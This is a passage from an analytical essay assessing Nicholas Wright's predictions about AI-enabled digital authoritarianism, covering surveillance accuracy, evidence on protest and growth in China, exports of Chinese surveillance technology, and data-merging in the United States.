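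The examples in the 2022 essay also mostly concern bad policy. A government can be badly misinformed about poverty and still be good at finding out who organised yesterday's march, especially from phone locations and payments, which are harder to fake than opinions. The information argument therefore seems to challenge Wright's claim about growth more than his claim about control. Farrell and colleagues grant that pervasive surveillance could be effective in the short term but expect trouble later. They give no date, so their prediction is about as hard to test as Wright's.

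### How accurate fear has to be

In a country of a billion adults, with the same invented rates as in the imaginary city of ten million (one dissident per 10,000 people and a model that is right 99% of the time), the model would correctly flag 99,000 dissidents and wrongly flag about 10 million other people. If an officer took half a day to question each person, the false alarms alone would take up five million working days.

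The obvious remedy is to question only the people whom a second, equally good model also flags:

| Whom the police question | Dissidents | Others | Share who are dissidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the first model flags | 99,000 | 9,999,000 | 1% |
| Only those whom both models flag | 98,010 | 99,990 | 50% |

That would be a huge gain, but it requires the two models to make unrelated mistakes. Models trained on the same police files would tend to flag the same innocent people. The 99% detection rate is also too high, since many future dissidents haven't yet done anything for a model to detect.

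A regime that relies on fear may not need the second model. A potential dissident is deterred by how much dissent would raise her own risk. In the illustration, dissent raises her chance of being flagged from 1% to 99%, so she still has a strong reason to keep quiet, even though 99 of every 100 people flagged are innocent. A higher share of wrong flags gives the police more work but has little effect on deterrence.

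But if the state ran the model every month and the errors were independent each time, about 11% of loyal people would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. If the punishment were also harsh, loyalty would start to look like poor protection. PRIO raises a related problem: people who know that the state is watching them may trust it less, and research has linked lower trust to more protest. Wright's mechanism can probably survive a lot of inaccuracy, but it works best when the punishment for a flag is mild enough that mistakes don't create enemies, which was far from the case in Xinjiang.

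### The limits Wright saw in 2019

Wright expected surveillance to keep needing many people because AI systems needed huge amounts of labelled data and handled context poorly. His example was a system that can't distinguish a baby holding a toothbrush from a baby holding a gun in a picture. People would have to label the data and check the output, so any plausible system would be only "semi-automated".

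Language models have removed much of both limits for text. An analyst can now write a sentence or two describing what to look for instead of labelling thousands of examples, and a model can usually interpret an argument or a joke well enough to identify what a post means.

Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) gives examples of this in intelligence work. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that suspected China-based operators aligned with the government had used its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026 to write dossiers, investigative "clue reports" and daily summaries on religious leaders and diaspora groups. Their targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan organisations and practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Other users, with links to Chinese police and state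 security, targeted people who organise commemorations of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. OpenAI had earlier reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on operations against dissidents.

Compiling a dossier used to take a trained person a lot of time, so this is a real change from 2019. The operators still chose the targets and asked for the reports, so the work is semi-automated in Wright's sense, though humans are doing less of it. Both disclosures come from American companies looking at their own users, and many of the targets lived outside mainland China. The disclosures are therefore better evidence of what Chinese security agencies want from language models than of how far those agencies have automated policing at home.

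At home, censors already filter posts automatically and now also have to control the text and video that AI models produce. According to official figures from September 2026, cited by Human Rights in China, the internet regulator's campaign against AI-generated content had removed more than 5.61 million items. The same notice describes tighter screening of training material and model output.

Prediction has changed less. A language model can summarise everything a person has written, but a system still needs records of who has protested before to predict who will protest next, and those records carry the biases that Farrell and colleagues describe. The Party also still relies on people, and PRIO points to the neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations that give it a presence in everyday life.

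### Unrest

The most direct evidence that AI suppresses protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues. They combined data on unrest across China with government contracts for facial recognition and records of what the contracted firms later developed. Local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition, and the purchases reduced later unrest. To separate cause from effect, they used variation in the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors. When the weather favoured protest, places that had already bought more of the technology had less unrest than places that had bought less.

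That is good evidence for Wright's view on control, and better than any he had in 2018. But PRIO cites the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests, as showing that incidents have kept rising while digital control has deepened. In 2022 anger at pandemic lockdowns grew over months into the "white paper" protests, in which people openly criticised the central leadership despite heavy censorship and surveillance.

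The two findings are compatible. Facial recognition could prevent some protests while unpaid wages, land seizures and a weaker economy cause more new ones. The rising count also depends partly on how well the monitor finds incidents that censors try to hide. Many Chinese protests concern wages, land or pollution, and a government can tolerate many of these if they stay local. The white paper protests are harder for Wright to explain, because they spread across cities and became political, which is what the system he describes should prevent first.

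### Growth

*AI-tocracy* also found a route to growth that Wright had not proposed. Firms that won police contracts then produced more new software for both commercial customers and the government, and the study found no detectable harm to firms without contracts. Spending on repression therefore worked partly as a subsidy for innovation. However, one industry's software output is a much narrower measure than income per person, and the study doesn't show that the money did more for growth than other uses would have.

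Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo, who study digital governance in China, told Hendrix (2026), in *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*, that pure command and control can't deliver both a thriving digital economy and political stability. The state needs technology companies for their data and expertise, which gives the companies some leverage. In Stockmann and Luo's nationally representative survey, the average internet user preferred less censorship, and many took steps to protect their privacy. Users also have some leverage, because some look for alternatives when a platform becomes too controlled, and companies sometimes relax their controls to keep them.

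On this account, China's economy grows because the state holds back on control. Wright argues nearly the reverse, that AI lets the state tighten control without sacrificing growth. Most of the evidence predates the pandemic, and Stockmann says such a survey would no longer be possible in China. She also sees smaller swings between loosening and tightening under Xi than under his predecessor. If the economy keeps innovating through a long period of tight control, that would support Wright's argument.

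Jennifer Lind's work on "smart authoritarianism" is the strongest support for the possibility Wright raised. She argues that China became a leading innovator under authoritarian rule because its leaders learned to limit the economic damage of repression. Many political scientists had thought such an outcome very unlikely. But China's income per person is still far below that of rich democracies, so it has not yet shown that a large authoritarian state can make its citizens rich in Wright's sense.

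## Whether the model spreads and democracies resist it

Wright predicts a new contest between types of regime, which can happen only if other governments copy the Chinese system or at least want to. In his chapter on global competition in the 2019 volume by Ahmed and colleagues, he treats the United States, China and Russia as "heartlands" that have rival models and compete for influence over swing states in Asia, Africa, Europe and elsewhere.

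Exports are the most visible part of this competition. Wright noted that China's approach to internet filtering had spread to Vietnam and Thailand, and that the Chinese AI company Yitu had reportedly supplied Malaysian police with wearable facial-recognition cameras. Only the United States and China have technology giants, so he expected their companies to compete directly in swing states.

He also thought adoption would be cheaper than before. The Stasi and the KGB needed large, expensive machinery, and North Korea paid for a vast network of human informers. Citizens now buy smartphones for their own reasons, so a government that can access the data already has much of the monitoring equipment it needs. People who would object to an authoritarian system may be happy to import the phones.

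Countries also compete, less visibly, over technical standards and norms. When a new forum for international AI standards first met in April 2018, the United States held the secretariat, Beijing hosted the meeting and a Huawei director chaired it. Wright adds that a model's appeal is only one source of influence, alongside military and economic power, old grievances and luck.

### Control systems as targets

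Wright warns that depending on a vast digital control system makes a state vulnerable in a new way. He asks what would happen if, in a crisis ten years on, the systems that govern a major city such as Chongqing were "essentially turned off". An American planner might see this as a limited cyberattack that kills nobody, but China's leaders, who care above all about staying in power, might see it as an attempt to overthrow them.

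This is the problem Wright described in his grey zone report, where the side that acts underestimates the effect on the other side. It is worse here because the United States would have no equivalent system to lose. Wright compares this imbalance to America's heavier dependence on satellites, which makes American satellites dangerously tempting targets. China would also feel less secure in peacetime, and each side's precautions could alarm the other. The danger is probably smaller while Chinese departments keep their data separate, because there is no single system to turn off.

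### Doubts from Wright's own contributors

James Lewis, of the think tank CSIS, gives five reasons why China's model will have limited influence:

1. Few people abroad admire its system of government, and its coercion of other countries causes resentment.
2. The Party's legitimacy at home is declining as the revolution recedes.
3. Innovation will slow as Xi returns to state direction, and China has no real data advantage, because American companies have more users worldwide.
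4. Influence depends partly on military power, and it is unclear that China will use AI in war better than the United States.
5. Surveillance appeals to a few governments but not to their citizens, and it works in China because of institutions of social control that other countries can't import.

Later events have weakened the third reason most. In a report for the National Endowment for Democracy, Valentin Weber, who also contributed to the 2019 volume, cites the January 2025 release of DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that Chinese companies are catching up in generative AI. The first reason matters less than it seems, since a government can buy cameras from a country its citizens dislike. The fifth is the most serious for Wright because it implies that buyers won't get China's results.

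Jaclyn Kerr argues that Russia's methods are easier to copy than China's. Russia barely censored the internet in the 2000s. After mass protests in 2011 and 2012, it turned to methods that are cheap and easy to deny. It blacklists a few websites to make examples of them, and a 2014 law made bloggers with more than 3,000 daily readers register with the state. Pro-government commentators flood discussions, and opposition sites go down because of supposed technical failures that suit the government. Pavel Durov, who founded the social network VKontakte, said he lost control of the company because he wouldn't disclose users' information or block opposition pages.

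These methods suit hybrid regimes, which still claim to respect democratic rights and would embarrass themselves by censoring everything. Former Soviet states can adopt them especially easily because they share laws, media markets and successors to the KGB. Kerr concedes that Russia may have ended up with this approach partly because it failed to build stronger censorship. In 2018 Russia tried to block Telegram, Durov's next company, but disrupted many other sites while the app kept working.

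If Kerr is right, authoritarian control of the internet could spread widely with very little AI. That fits Wright's category of the digital hybrid regime, but it weakens his claim that recent advances in AI make the new contest possible.

Rachel Esplin Odell thinks the Chinese Communist Party's surveillance comes from fear. In her account, the Party's legitimacy depends on growth, further growth requires painful reforms, and the Party worries that failure would bring mass unrest. She interprets China's trade deals, development projects and naval expansion as largely attempts to secure growth within the international order, and disagrees with the common Western assumption that a government so controlling at home must want to overturn that order. She warns that treating these efforts as a campaign against the West strengthens hardliners in Beijing.

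Odell's three cases don't include internet governance, where China has openly pushed for different rules, so her argument is weaker on Wright's own subject. Wright does acknowledge that China may see these efforts as defensive. Odell's account also makes his warning about escalation more plausible, because a frightened government is more likely to treat an attack on its control systems as an attack on its survival.

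### Who sells and who buys

Weber's chapter in the 2019 volume describes three groups of Chinese exporters. State agencies send trainers, such as those from a military intelligence division who taught Sri Lankan officials to filter websites. State-owned companies take on security projects, such as a $1.2 billion system in Venezuela that included 30,000 cameras. Weber considers private companies the most eager to open new markets. They mainly want profit, so their sales would probably continue even if Beijing had no interest in spreading its model.

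Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, gathered 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021, mostly by searching company websites and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was close behind with 215. The averages per importing country are surprising:

| Supplier | Deals per mature democracy | Deals per weak democracy or autocracy |
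|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much, and even the less democratic group made only about a quarter of its deals with China. These figures are numbers of deals, so a single camera contract counts as much as a national system.

However, richer countries buy more advanced technology of every kind. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other frontier technologies, such as robotics. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more surveillance AI than their imports of those technologies would suggest, and they favoured China as a supplier. American exports were not similarly skewed towards these regimes.

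The timing of imports reveals more about governments' motives. Autocracies and weak democracies imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, with no sign of a rise beforehand. They didn't import more of other frontier technologies in those years, and mature democracies didn't show the same pattern. This suggests that the buyers wanted to control unrest, since a government that only wanted to manage traffic would have no reason to buy more during protests.

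### Whether buyers become more repressive

Institutions in these countries also tended to erode in the same years, but Beraja and two of his co-authors, writing in the Taipei Times (2024), describe both the imports and the erosion as results of a regime's pursuit of greater control.

Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, come closer to isolating the effect of the technology. They studied 153 projects by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, worth about $1.6 billion in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a project, they used data from countries without one to estimate what would have happened otherwise. In autocracies, Huawei's technology increased digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering, and repression of people for what they posted. They found none of these effects in democracies.

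This is probably the best evidence for both halves of Wright's view. Chinese technology helps authoritarian governments repress, and democratic institutions seem to restrain its use. But the data stop in 2017, before most of the recent progress in AI, and many of the projects were ordinary telecommunications networks. The method also can't rule out that governments had already decided to crack down and bought the equipment for that purpose.

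Carter and Carter found that market size, demand for cheap telecommunications and earlier Chinese aid explained which countries received Huawei's technology, but regime type did not. Beraja and colleagues' result probably differs because the two groups counted different technologies. Governments of all kinds want phone networks, while facial recognition has fewer uses. An autocracy may therefore buy a network for ordinary reasons and learn later how useful it is for repression.

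### Equipment without the regime

The newest figures come from a March 2026 report on 11 African countries by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre. Together their governments have spent at least $2 billion on AI-enabled cameras, control centres and similar systems, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Nigeria has spent the most, at more than $470 million. The total exceeds the value of all the Huawei projects in Carter and Carter's worldwide data, although the two totals cover different goods. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, Nyabiage reports, and Chinese banks are increasingly providing the money. According to ADF Magazine, a US military publication, the loans require the borrower to buy Chinese technology.

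Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the report, says in IPS's *AI* (2026) that governments are using these systems to monitor dissent. The report warns of a slide into digital authoritarianism if countries don't add safeguards soon, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. The buyers include Mauritius and Senegal as well as Egypt and Zimbabwe, which have bought similar equipment but still have different types of regime.

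Rogier Creemers, a China specialist at Leiden University, drew this distinction in the 2019 volume. He expected companies such as Alibaba, which sold Kuala Lumpur its "City Brain" to manage traffic, to keep expanding abroad. But he thought that if Beijing pressed other governments to adopt China's methods of social management, it would strain its commitment to non-interference and could provoke a backlash.

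In his 2025 report, Weber answers the objection that most countries lack the money or the police to use such systems. Chinese sellers offer free trials, subsidised prices and state loans, and they let Ecuador pay in oil. They also train the buyer's police. In Zambia, Huawei engineers helped officials get into opposition politicians' phones after the officials failed on their own.

Weber adds that China isn't unusual in having a large security apparatus. East Germany had one agent for every 6.5 citizens if part-time informers count, while China had about one police officer for every 700 people a decade ago. The comparison is lopsided because the Chinese figure leaves out informers, but he is right that many autocracies have plenty of people to do security work. His better point is that a government doesn't need to match China to frighten its critics.

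Weber counts more than 80 countries with Chinese AI surveillance technology, and many will probably stay with their suppliers because switching is expensive. But he finds that some governments with huge surveillance systems store the data and use it haphazardly against particular people. That is useful for persecuting a journalist, but it falls well short of the population-wide prediction that Wright described.

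A few countries have copied more than the hardware. With help from the Chinese company ZTE, Venezuela built a "fatherland card" whose database combines party membership, medical history, personal finances and social media use. Carter and Carter quote a Venezuelan adviser who said that "what we saw in China changed everything". Pakistan, Nepal and Cambodia have pursued gateways that would send all international internet traffic through a point the government controls. Venezuela is an awkward example for Wright, though, because economic growth was supposed to make the model attractive and Venezuela's economy had collapsed.

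The tools have clearly spread, but there is much less evidence that the regime model has. Most buyers seem to pick the parts that suit them, and often to use them alongside the cheaper methods Kerr describes.

### Wright's advice to democracies

Wright ends the 2018 essay with three strategies for democracies. They should first limit surveillance at home, break up and regulate the technology giants, and stop both companies and governments from combining personal data, with narrow exceptions such as counter-terrorism. They should then help swing states build digital infrastructure, and use the resulting influence to keep those governments from combining data. Finally, they should push back against the authoritarian heartlands without starting a cycle of retaliation.

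The pandemic made the first of these harder, because tracking infections requires surveillance. In another *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Coronavirus and the Future of Surveillance" (April 2020), Wright urged democracies to offer an alternative to authoritarian methods. That August he developed the idea in a report for the National Endowment for Democracy, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms* (Wright, 2020). He accepts that surveillance can do a great deal of good. Nineteenth-century Britain needed inspectors to protect factory workers and stop epidemics, and it became more democratic as it hired them. He is concerned about what designers call affordances, the actions that a tool makes possible whatever its original purpose.

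Wright's most distinctive proposal is to keep government departments' data in separate silos, although consultants and the World Bank usually tell governments to combine it. He thinks combining it is dangerous because only separation denies a would-be surveillance state the data it needs to train its AI. He compares silos to the separation of powers, which makes government slower and messier but also makes tyranny harder. Agencies could still share data case by case, with permission. Silos also limit the damage from theft, as the United States learned when Chinese hackers stole the records of about 22 million people from its federal personnel office.

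Wright is persuasive about the risk but says little about what would be lost by restricting data sharing. He says it isn't obvious that services would suffer if tax officials couldn't freely see medical records, but that is an easy case. Matching benefit payments against death records is a harder one, because it saves money and threatens hardly anyone. Case-by-case permission would allow it, but many reasonable permissions could add up to the merged system he fears.

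Wright also wants democracies to reclaim "digital sovereignty", which China and Russia use to justify state control of the internet. In his version, a state governs data through laws and courts that also protect people from the state. It might, for instance, let companies analyse its citizens' sensitive data only in countries that meet certain standards. This would give swing states an option between a borderless internet and the Chinese model.

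Wright worries about decisions on technical standards that few people notice. One proposal at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, would have given every connected device a permanent identifier registered with a government. Powerful democracies can ignore such standards, but poorer countries often adopt them because they can't afford to write their own. Wright acknowledges that China had limited influence, holding under 10% of the secretariats at one major standards body in 2018. He also warns that pushing back too hard could split the system in two.

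### Merging data in the United States

Wright's "guarded optimism" about democracies rests mainly on path dependence, the tendency of countries with strong traditions of liberty to use new technology in keeping with those traditions. His main example is Total Information Awareness, a programme that DARPA began after the September 2001 attacks to combine medical, financial and other data. Civil liberties groups and the media objected, and Congress cut off its funding. Wright admits that some workarounds survived in secret, so the success was only partial.

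In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". In it he told agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, to share and consolidate data between agencies, and to obtain data from state programmes that receive federal money. The stated reason was that barriers between agencies cause duplication and hide fraud and overpayments. The order made presidential policy of the conventional wisdom that Wright had attacked five years earlier.

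Agencies soon began to link records. In April 2025 the Treasury agreed to let the tax service give immigration officers the addresses of some people they were seeking. The Department of Homeland Security also connected Social Security records to its system for checking immigration status and citizenship. Unions and taxpayer groups sued, arguing that privacy and tax laws prohibit agencies from reusing personal data in this way. Critics feared that immigrants would stop filing tax returns.

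In June of that year, the Supreme Court let the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. But in November a federal judge stopped the Internal Revenue Service from sharing addresses, finding that this was probably unlawful.

Linking tax and immigration records falls far short of predicting dissent across a whole population, and opponents could fight it openly in court, which nobody in Xinjiang can do. To that extent, the checks Wright relied on were working. But Congress stopped Total Information Awareness while researchers were still building it. In 2025, by contrast, the president himself ordered agencies to merge records they already held, so opponents were often trying to undo work that had already begun.

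Wright's reasoning about affordances implies that a merged database is a risk even if the officials who build it only want to catch fraud, because a later government can use it for something else. American officials didn't need China's example to want one. Wright had expected competition with digital authoritarian states to make democracies more careful about surveillance, but in this case it didn't stop the United States from removing the barrier he most wanted to keep.
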